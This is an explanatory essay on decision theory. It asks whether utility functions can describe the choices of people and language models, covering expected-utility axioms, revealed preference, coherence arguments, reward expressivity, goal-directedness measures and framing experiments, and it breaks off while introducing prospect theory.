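# Do Utility Functions Describe the Values of Language Models and Humans?

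## Preferences, utility functions and what counts as a good fit

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy and which risks they will take. Philosophers use them to work out what it would be rational to choose. In AI research, engineers who want a machine to serve people need a description of what people want, and a utility function is the standard candidate. Researchers who worry about how advanced AI systems will behave also often model those systems as maximisers of their own utility functions.

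Both uses assume that the agent's choices are consistent enough for such a function to exist, and they may not be. People's choices shift with the wording of a question and with the other options on offer, and so do the choices of language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots. Experiments can partly answer whether a utility function can still describe either of them, but interpreting the results requires first deciding what the function should rank and how closely it has to match the choices.

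### From a ranking to numbers

A preference is a comparison between options. An agent prefers cherries to blueberries if she considers cherries more desirable, and she is indifferent if she considers the two equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on these comparisons. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

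In an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Yolanda prefers cherries to blueberries, blueberries to strawberries and, as transitivity requires, cherries to strawberries. Hausman turns a ranking like hers into numbers by listing the options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and ties on the same line, and then numbering the lines from the bottom. Strawberries get 1, blueberries 2 and cherries 3. These numbers are a utility function, and so are 5, 6 and 900, because only the order matters. Each number marks an option's place in the ranking, not an amount of pleasure or something Yolanda pursues.

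If she instead prefers strawberries to cherries and keeps her other two preferences, no utility function can represent her preferences. It would have to satisfy U(cherries) > U(blueberries) > U(strawberries) > U(cherries), which would make U(cherries) larger than itself.

Incompleteness causes a different problem, because some options then have no settled place in the ranking. For example, an agent may be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. She need not be indifferent between them. If she were, a small improvement to either option would make her prefer it, but she may well remain undecided. A lack of preference that survives such an improvement is called a preferential gap.

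For a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. For infinite sets, the economist Gérard Debreu proved a version of this result that adds a continuity condition. Without that condition, a utility function may not exist. For example, someone who ranks cars by fuel efficiency, and uses acceleration only to break ties, has complete and transitive preferences, but no utility function represents them if both qualities vary continuously. Such results are called representation theorems. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) describes them as showing that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective rationalises it.

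### Lotteries and expected utility

An agent's ranking of guaranteed outcomes does not determine its choices under risk. For example, a coin flip between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, while a flip between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second flip then has an average of 5 and looks better. To get utilities that can be meaningfully averaged, one has to ask the agent about gambles.

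John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this in 1944. A lottery, in their sense, yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. They put four axioms on an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: her comparisons of lotteries contain no cycles of the kind that defeated the fruit ranking.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
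- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of A, and otherwise C, whatever C may be.

They proved that preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function U on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

EU(L) = Σ p(o)U(o),

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery L and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

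Each of the axioms can be disputed. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough chance of death for ten dollars, but many people say they wouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence is more troublesome because people violate it in experiments and often see nothing wrong with doing so.

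To construct U from Yolanda's original, orderly ranking of the fruit, we first set U(strawberries) = 0 and U(cherries) = 1. We then offer her a choice between blueberries for certain and a lottery over cherries and strawberries, and raise the chance of cherries until she is indifferent. If this happens at 3/4, then U(blueberries) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. We can now use U to predict her other choices. For example, a fair coin flip between cherries and strawberries has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should turn it down for blueberries.

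The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we had used 1 and 5 instead, blueberries would have a utility of 4 and the coin flip 3, and Yolanda would make the same choice. Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change her choices, so her preferences determine U only up to scale and zero point. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way. This matters for combining the values of several people, because Yolanda's 0.75 and her neighbour's 0.75 may represent very different strengths of desire, and we can't tell from their choices among lotteries.

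Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage's 1954 theory does not. His agents rank acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every way the world might turn out. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, assigns a miserable stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, we can derive from them a probability function for her beliefs and a utility function for her desires. But she must rank every conceivable act, including one that produces a miserable wet stroll in dry weather. No experimenter will ever collect such a ranking, so Andrews recommends tests designed for finite data, such as Sydney Afriat's theorem on purchases at varying prices. Choices that pass Afriat's test are consistent with utility maximisation, though typically with many different utility functions.

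### Fitting, computing and being obliged

People easily confuse three claims: that a utility function can represent an agent's choices, that the agent computes one internally, and that the agent ought to have one. The theorems establish only the first, and only for agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, illustrate how we can represent a system in a way that doesn't describe how it works. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it doesn't follow that there is a teller inside. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximiser of expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in peril but goes on protecting her. Because his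 choices are the same, a representation theorem applied to them would still give his old utilities, which no longer describe his mind.

Such a state may be psychologically impossible, but that claim relies on an extra assumption about how desires produce choices, and the assumption needs its own evidence. Meacham and Weisberg doubt that it will get much, because many other things intervene between desire and choice. For example, plenty of people who know that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. The same point applies to machines. *Values*, a wiki page from the AI research group Dovetail, notes that an ordering over states can describe what a system optimises for even if nothing inside the system stores that ordering.

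The argument that people ought to maximise expected utility because their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms fails in a similar way. Suppose Jones has a glass of old malt whisky, and drinking it has the highest expected utility by his own standards, but he pours it down the sink. He has broken none of the axioms if his behaviour as a whole matches that of a puritanical person who maximises expected utility. So even if everyone's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, it follows only that everyone ought to be representable as maximising expected utility. The claim that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms also needs a defence. The best known is the money pump argument, on which an agent with cyclical preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off by her own preferences.

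Meacham and Weisberg argue that if utilities are defined as whatever numbers the theorem yields, the advice to maximise expected utility becomes empty. Everyone who has utilities in this sense maximises expected utility by definition, and people who violate the axioms have no utilities. This is a serious problem for a theory of rationality, but less serious for a forecaster, provided the numbers predict choices correctly.

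### States, trajectories and policies

To describe an agent that acts many times in succession, we need terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by acting and receiving rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment. A trajectory is a complete history of states and actions. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history. Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) use a narrower definition, in which the probabilities depend only on the current state. For a language model, the state can be the text so far, the action can be the next fragment of a word, and the trajectory can be the finished transcript.

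A policy and the workings of the environment together give every trajectory a probability, which is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each action and each resulting state (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Adopting a policy therefore amounts to entering a lottery whose prizes are trajectories, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies directly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that a function from trajectories to numbers can capture preferences over such lotteries if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that a reward computed from the agent's most immediate experience can capture them only if they also satisfy a further axiom.

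The theorist must still choose an outcome space, the set of things that the utility function ranks. It might contain world states, whole trajectories or short text descriptions. Coarse descriptions can make a sensible person look erratic. Hausman has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", because it depends on whether he is eating cereal at 7 a.m. or has just mowed the lawn on a hot afternoon. Finer descriptions solve this problem, but they can also make inconsistent choices look consistent. Yolanda's three choices no longer form a cycle if "strawberries when the alternative was cherries" and "strawberries when the alternative was blueberries" count as different outcomes. Her choices then fit a ranking with the first of these at the top, followed by cherries, blueberries and finally the second. If the outcomes are whole trajectories, any behaviour fits some utility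 function.

### Stated and revealed preference

The theorems begin with preferences, but an experimenter can observe only answers and actions. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. From 1938 on, Paul Samuelson hoped to build consumer theory on choice alone. If a shopper takes x when y is available, she reveals that x is at least as good to her as y, and an observer can construct a complete, transitive ranking from sufficiently consistent choices.

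This approach makes preferences complete automatically, because an agent always does something. However, it misinterprets choices based on false beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when she is only asleep. On Samuelson's reading, he prefers death to eloping with her. Hausman concludes that choices are evidence of preferences only when combined with assumptions about the chooser's beliefs. Most philosophers agree and treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, though revealed preference theory still has defenders, at least for use in empirical economics.

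*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. It defines stated preferences as the principles a model articulates in response to general prompts, and revealed preferences as the patterns in its decisions in concrete scenarios. How well the two agree depends heavily on which answers are allowed. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract and then decide 3,000 moral dilemmas in which those values conflict. They compared the resulting rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When every question forced a choice between two answers, the correlation for one large model, Llama-3.1-405B, was about 0.2. It was about 0.7 when the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. When they could give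 those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

That last drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers discarded the neutral answers and some models gave almost nothing else. It does show how forcing a choice can make preferences appear complete. The vocabulary is also an issue, because a model that picks an option in a written dilemma is answering a hypothetical question, whereas Samuelson inferred preferences from what shoppers actually bought.

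### Three standards of fit

A utility function can match an agent's choices in stronger and weaker senses. It may reproduce the choices the modeller used to build it. It may predict other choices that the modeller set aside beforehand, made by the same agent in the same kind of situation. The share of these it predicts correctly is its held-out accuracy. Or it may predict choices in new contexts, with different options, wording or stakes.

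A model's fit to an agent's past choices can be almost no evidence for the model, since a table listing those choices would fit them too. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, the economist Annie Liang (2025) describes a way to measure a model's flexibility by testing how well it fits randomly generated patterns of behaviour. A score of 0 means that the model can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline does. Prospect theory, a rival to expected utility theory that allows for distorted probabilities and treats losses differently from gains, scored 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes. Its close fit to people's behaviour with such lotteries may therefore reflect its flexibility more than its truth.

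Testing a model on held-out choices guards against memorising, but a model that passes may still predict poorly in other settings. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares methods for predicting the sure sum that people regard as equal in value to a lottery. Within most groups of subjects, flexible machine-learning algorithms predicted slightly better than expected utility theory and prospect theory. The economic models did better when the researchers fitted each method on one group and tested it on another. As a multiple of the best achievable error, prospect theory's error was 1.02 at the 5th percentile and 2.62 at the 95th, while the figures for a random forest, one of the flexible algorithms, were 1.02 and 6.42. The gap almost disappeared among groups that had faced the same lotteries, which suggests that the economic models' advantage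 came more from predicting choices over unfamiliar lotteries than from predicting the choices of unfamiliar people. The lotteries were simple gambles for money, so the result may not hold for moral dilemmas or political values.

Wording effects also limit how accurate a model can be. Liang observes that if an agent values the same lottery differently when it is described in different words, no model based only on the lottery can predict every answer. A modeller may add the wording to the description of the options, which enlarges the outcome space. Or she may use a random utility model, in which each option's utility varies from choice to choice, and predict how often the agent will choose each option.

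Yolanda's three past choices form a cycle, so if the outcomes are fruits, no utility function reproduces all three, and the best one gets two right. If each outcome is a fruit paired with the alternative she was offered, a function can reproduce all three, but it assigns no utility to either option in a new choice, such as one between cherries and a mango. Whether a utility function describes her therefore depends on the outcome space and on the standard of fit, and the same is true of people in general and of language models.

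## Can a utility function over whole histories fit any behaviour?

If an agent follows a fixed rule, there is always a utility function over histories that it maximises perfectly. The short proof applies equally to a chess champion and to a robot that lies twitching on the floor. So we can't predict what an agent will do from knowing only that it maximises the expected value of some function of its history. Calling an agent a utility maximiser becomes informative only if we limit what the function can rank or how complicated it can be, or if we use the function to predict choices that we didn't use to build it.

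### The construction

Let π be any deterministic policy, meaning one that picks a single action after every possible history. Let U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π picks at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a policy is then the probability that all of its actions match π's. For π this probability is 1, the maximum possible, so π maximises expected U. This holds however unpredictable the environment is, because U depends only on how the agent responds to events. A policy that differs from π only in a situation that arises with probability 0.1 has an expected utility of 0.9.

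The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't rule out any behaviour when utility is assigned to whole histories. They restrict how preferences among lotteries fit together, but an agent that adopts a policy has chosen only one lottery over histories, and one choice can't violate those restrictions.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a similar function to argue that a suitable reward for an AI system exists in principle. If the system receives a reward only while its history is one in which it behaves as its user intends, then behaving as intended is optimal. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the same idea to answer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear to us to maximise expected utility. Shah replied that any behaviour fits that description, as Richard Ngo recounts in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*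 (2019). Even an agent that twitches on the ground fits it, as does one that always takes the option labelled "A". Both examples appear in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021).

A common variant of the construction adds 1 to the utility for each matching action. This can give another policy a higher utility than π if the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose π ends the episode after three steps and so gets 3. A policy that deviates once to extend the episode to ten steps, and matches π on the other nine, gets 9. The all-or-nothing version avoids this problem because a single deviation reduces the total to 0.

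### Policies that randomise

Language models usually generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next fragment and drawing one according to those probabilities, so their policy isn't deterministic. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.7U(yes) + 0.3U(no). This is the maximum only if U(yes) = U(no), because otherwise the model would do better by always giving the answer with higher utility. But if the utilities are equal, a model that says "yes" 10% of the time does just as well.

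The same holds for longer interactions. Over a finite number of steps, a randomising policy is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random at the start and then following it. Its expected utility is therefore a weighted average of the expected utilities of the policies it mixes, so it is optimal only if all of them are. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no utility function makes playing each move with probability one third the only optimal policy, because whenever that policy is optimal, always playing rock is too.

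A randomising policy still maximises some utility function. For example, we can set U(h) = 1 if the policy gives every action in h some chance, and 0 otherwise. But a language model normally gives every fragment at least a tiny chance, so this function assigns 1 to every transcript, sensible or not, and doesn't help us predict what the model will write.

We can recover the frequencies in two ways, and both make the fit trivial again. The first is to count the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers, as part of the history. The sampling policy then becomes deterministic and the original construction applies. The second is to stop requiring maximisation and use a random utility model, such as one in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(U). If we set the utility of each transcript to the logarithm of its probability under the language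 model, we reproduce every frequency exactly, but the utilities only restate the language model's probabilities in a different notation.

### Round trips and thousand-year books

Ngo considers two definitions of coherent behaviour. In the first, outcomes are states of the world at an instant, and an agent is coherent if we can assign each state a fixed value so that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value from then on. In the second, outcomes are complete trajectories of the universe, and Ngo agrees with Shah that any observed choices would then be coherent.

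His example is an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley and another $50 to return to San Francisco, although it could have stayed put each time. If the outcomes are cities, these payments imply that San Jose is worth at least $50 more to the agent than San Francisco, Berkeley at least $50 more than San Jose, and San Francisco at least $50 more than Berkeley. San Francisco would then be worth at least $150 more than itself, so no utility function over cities fits. If the outcomes are trajectories, a utility function can fit the behaviour by giving the round trip a higher utility than staying in San Francisco. Such behaviour need not be irrational, since a tourist might make similar payments to enjoy the trip.

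Yudkowsky treats this kind of round trip as a failure of coherence, so he must be assuming that the utility function ranks states rather than trajectories. But no coherence theorem requires that. The claim that training would remove a taste for pointless round trips needs separate evidence about training.

Ranking only states would also exclude some sensible goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world settles whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end would not be satisfied with playing the final note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. Ngo thinks that most people's ethics is like this too, since they care about how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. A technical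 objection is that if the laws of physics are reversible, the present state contains a full record of the past. Ngo answers that ranking states would then be no more restrictive than ranking trajectories.

No agent ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older and with new memories, so a utility function over complete states can avoid the contradiction by giving different values to the San Francisco she left and the one she returned to. The same goes for someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later. We would normally call that inconsistent because we ignore the extra second and the memory of having refused, but nothing in the theorems requires us to ignore them. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about "goal-directedness", which is openly a matter of judgement. He has since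 added that he is no longer confident the two definitions are useful, though he stands by the broad argument.

### When two outcomes count as one

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of fine individuation. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclical, but Maurice can avoid the cycle in the same way as Yolanda. Staying at home is cowardly only if the alternative is mountaineering, so "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are different outcomes.

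Maurice's reply is reasonable, but if any difference is enough to separate two outcomes, then everyone can give a reply like it and nobody can violate transitivity. We also can't check his ranking by experiment, because he ranks one way of staying at home above the other, and no choice could ever offer him both.

Broome solves this by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice can justify a preference, but a one-second delay in the offer of an ice cream can't. Transitivity then rules out some patterns of choice again. However, we now need a view about which preferences are reasonable before we can say whether someone's choices are consistent. We could instead ask Maurice which distinctions he was drawing, but then we would be relying on his testimony as well as his choices.

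Suppose a language model picks x over y under one wording of a question and y over x under another. No utility function over x and y fits both choices. A function that treats each option under each wording as a separate outcome does fit, if it assigns utility 1 to x under the first wording and y under the second, and 0 to the other two outcomes. By Broome's test we should usually reject this function, because a change of wording gives no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Even a forecaster who doesn't care whether the distinction is reasonable can't use the four utilities to predict the model's choice under a third wording.

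### Counting the numbers

We can measure how well a utility function summarises data by comparing the number of utilities it needs with the number of answers it reproduces. Suppose an experimenter asks a model to compare 500 outcomes two at a time, which gives 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. If a utility function over the 500 outcomes fits, 500 numbers reproduce all 124,750 answers, and each number helps to determine 499 of them. If we instead treat an outcome as a new one each time it appears in a pair, we need 2 × 124,750 = 249,500 numbers, and each helps to determine only one answer. This utility function is twice as long as a list of the answers.

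The function with 500 numbers could have failed to fit, so its success is informative. If the model always states a strict preference, there are 2^124,750 possible patterns of answers. Only 500! of these, or about 2^3,767, correspond to a ranking. An agent that tossed a coin for each answer would have practically no chance of producing one of them. The function with separate copies fits every pattern, so it would score 0 on Liang's scale of flexibility.

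Many useful models lie between these extremes. If the experimenter uses three wordings and gives each outcome a separate utility under each one, she still needs only 1,500 numbers to describe 374,250 answers. If the wording affects the model's choices, her description will be more accurate than one with 500 numbers.

### Complexity and counterfactual choices

A modeller can apply this idea by penalising complicated utility functions. Two programs could predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other simulates the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and selects the movement with the highest utility, where twitching on schedule has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0. Both make the same predictions, but the second program is much longer, and its utility function has to contain the twitching schedule anyway.

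For a chess program, by contrast, the description "it looks for moves that lead to checkmate" is far shorter than a table of the moves it would make in every position. Someone who has never seen the program's code can use this description to predict that it will take an undefended queen. Both machines maximise some utility function, but saying so is useful only for the chess program.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, though changing the language adds at most a constant. Under a looser standard, we say a system has a utility function whenever that is our most convenient way to predict it. Whether a system meets this standard depends heavily on who is predicting. A person who knows little about computers may best predict her laptop by treating it as having goals, but this reflects her ignorance and gives her no reason to fear that the laptop will seek power.

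Shah's construction starts with a policy and builds a utility function to fit it. We could also test a utility function against what the agent would choose if its options were different. If we could offer the agent a choice between any two histories, or any two lotteries over histories, its choices might form a cycle, and then no utility function over histories would fit them. So if we know an agent's counterfactual choices, we can test whether it maximises expected utility, as long as we don't count each offer as part of the history. Shah's argument still holds when we know only that a system is intelligent, because then we don't know its counterfactual choices.

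Experimenters can rarely offer whole histories, but they can change the environment and test their predictions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved one square at a time towards a goal in a grid. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference to how well the model did. We would expect this if the model valued reaching the goal. The researchers then placed a key in a grid with no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. A utility function that depends only on reaching the goal fails to predict these detours. A function over whole histories can fit them, but only after someone has observed them.

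This kind of prediction also has theoretical limits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well an observer can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming the agent is guided by a model of the world. As Arghal and colleagues summarise the difficulty, the agent's model may not match the real environment, which restricts what an observer can infer about the agent's goals.

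### From histories to rewards

In reinforcement learning, designers usually give the agent a numerical reward at each step, and the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount on later ones. If the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, this is no restriction at all. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the recipe, which is to make the reward for each step equal to the change in utility that the step brings:

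r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole history. But the agent, or whoever supplies its rewards, may need a perfect memory to compute them.

Designers therefore usually work with Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's most recent experience. The further axiom that makes this possible is called temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that this multiply the difference in utility between them by some factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, which may depend on t but not on A or B:

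u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

If preferences satisfy this condition as well as the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, then the utility of a history equals the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest. An earlier step may make the choice between A and B matter less, but can't reverse the preference.

Some simple tasks do require a reversal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, simplified here. An agent passes through two states and chooses action 1 or action 2 in each. Its designer wants it to choose different actions in the two states and doesn't mind which comes first. The rewards for actions 1 and 2 are a₁ and a₂ in the first state, and b₁ and b₂ in the second. The designer needs a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁ each to be larger than both a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. This is impossible, because the first two sums add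 up to the same total as the last two. A utility function over histories can represent this preference, and so can a Markov reward if the second state includes a record of the first action.

Such failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and looked for a reward that made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no such reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithm finds a reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. So we can check the claim that a Markov reward captures a given task and may find it false, unlike the claim that some utility function over histories fits.

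However, even a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this with a reward of +1 for the action the policy picks and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this version of the problem "rather trivial". They ask instead whether a reward can reproduce a designer's ranking of all the policies, including the mediocre ones that training may produce. If the designer has several objectives, a Markov reward can do this only if she trades them off at fixed rates. Except in degenerate cases, no Markov reward can rank policies by safety and use speed only to break ties, or rank them by how well they do on their worst objective.

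A designer who writes down a reward function therefore rules out some goals, perhaps without realising it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these include goals that leave some outcomes incomparable and goals whose parts have no common measure.

### Scoring the fit

We can also ask how much a particular utility function helps us predict an agent, instead of whether some function fits its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for this called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. In its example, a mouse has a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function assigns +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

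Since a goal-directed agent may be incompetent, the method covers every level of expected utility the mouse could achieve. For each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves it, to assume as little as possible about the mouse. For a single choice, these policies give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and when β is large, it nearly always goes for the cheese. The best prediction for this mouse comes from β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of moving towards the cheese.

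The score is how much this prediction improves on a random guess, measured in average log-probability. The prediction achieves 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, and a random guess achieves log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function, with a negative β, predicts its moves perfectly.

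If we don't know the utility function, we can search a class of functions and take the highest score. But if the functions can rank the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative. They avoid the problem by ranking only things such as the states that result from the agent's actions.

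Even then, the function with the highest score may not be the agent's real objective. In one experiment, researchers placed goal regions of four sizes in a small grid and scored an optimal policy for each. When scored against its actual reward, the policy did worse as the region grew, since more policies would do well on that reward by accident. But the highest score over the functions in the class stayed high. The optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that valued only those squares predicted the policies' behaviour better than the actual reward did.

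Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. The mouse may want this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each description yields a different utility function and possibly a different score, so in their view the score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. They are right that the score depends on the description, and MacDermott and colleagues treat it as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But this doesn't make the choice of description arbitrary, because the three descriptions predict different behaviour if someone replaces the cheese with another piece or with a different food. An experimenter can often decide between them by making the swap.

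## Choice experiments with people

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices to which many sensible people give answers that no utility function over money can reproduce. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a version of them to 72 people in *Prospect Theory* (1979), with prizes in Israeli pounds:

| Choice | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
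| First | A: 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| First | B: 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| Second | C: 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| Second | D: 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |

We can set U(0) = 0. An expected utility maximiser who prefers B to A must then have

U(2,400) > 0.33U(2,500) + 0.66U(2,400),

which simplifies to 0.34U(2,400) > 0.33U(2,500). But if she prefers C to D, then 0.33U(2,500) > 0.34U(2,400). These contradict each other whatever the values of U, so it doesn't help to assume that people are cautious, or that each extra pound matters less to them than the last. We get the second choice from the first by removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options. The independence axiom implies that removing a shared component shouldn't change anyone's ranking, but it changed the ranking of most people in this group.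 Tversky and Kahneman (1992) put the lesson in terms of probabilities: the step from 0.99 to 1 has more impact on people than the step from 0.10 to 0.11.

The prizes in that study were imaginary, but Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found a similar effect when one participant in ten, picked at random, played for real money. Of 77 people, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. In another group of 81, only 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. For an expected utility maximiser, both choices depend on whether U(30) is greater than 0.8U(45). Maximisers may disagree about that, but two similar groups of them should split in about the same way. These groups differed by 36 percentage points.

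A third group of 85 people considered a game with two stages. There was a 75% chance that the game would end at the first stage with no prize. Anyone who reached the second stage would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but people had to choose between these before the game began. The $30 was chosen by 74% of them. Because they chose in advance, their overall options were a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, the same as in the second group. They seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain.

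This result is harder to accommodate than Allais's. The second and third groups ranked the same lotteries differently, so no single function of the prizes and their probabilities can fit both rankings. If people only violated independence, a theorist could drop that axiom and still give every lottery a value.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. Tversky and Kahneman told 152 students that one programme would save 200 people, while another had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. They told another 155 students that under one programme 400 people would die, while under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first programme.

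If the outcomes are numbers of survivors, both groups were comparing U(200) with ⅓U(600) + ⅔U(0). If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. The students answered brief classroom questionnaires, but Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

A sceptic could reply that "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 open, so the two wordings may not describe quite the same outcome. Another of their problems avoids this worry, because it involves only sums of money. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

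- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain with the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whether they win or lose. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

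Any utility function on which more money is better therefore predicts the unanimous answer but not the popular one. The participants obviously wanted more money, but they evaluated each decision separately and didn't add up the results, even though the instructions encouraged them to. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern. This is difficult to model because people may not be ranking the final outcomes at all. They may care instead about the gains and losses in front of them, and how many decisions they consider together depends on how the decisions are presented.

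### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory to predict choices like these. Suppose a gamble yields x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise leaves things as they are. Its value in the theory is

w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y),

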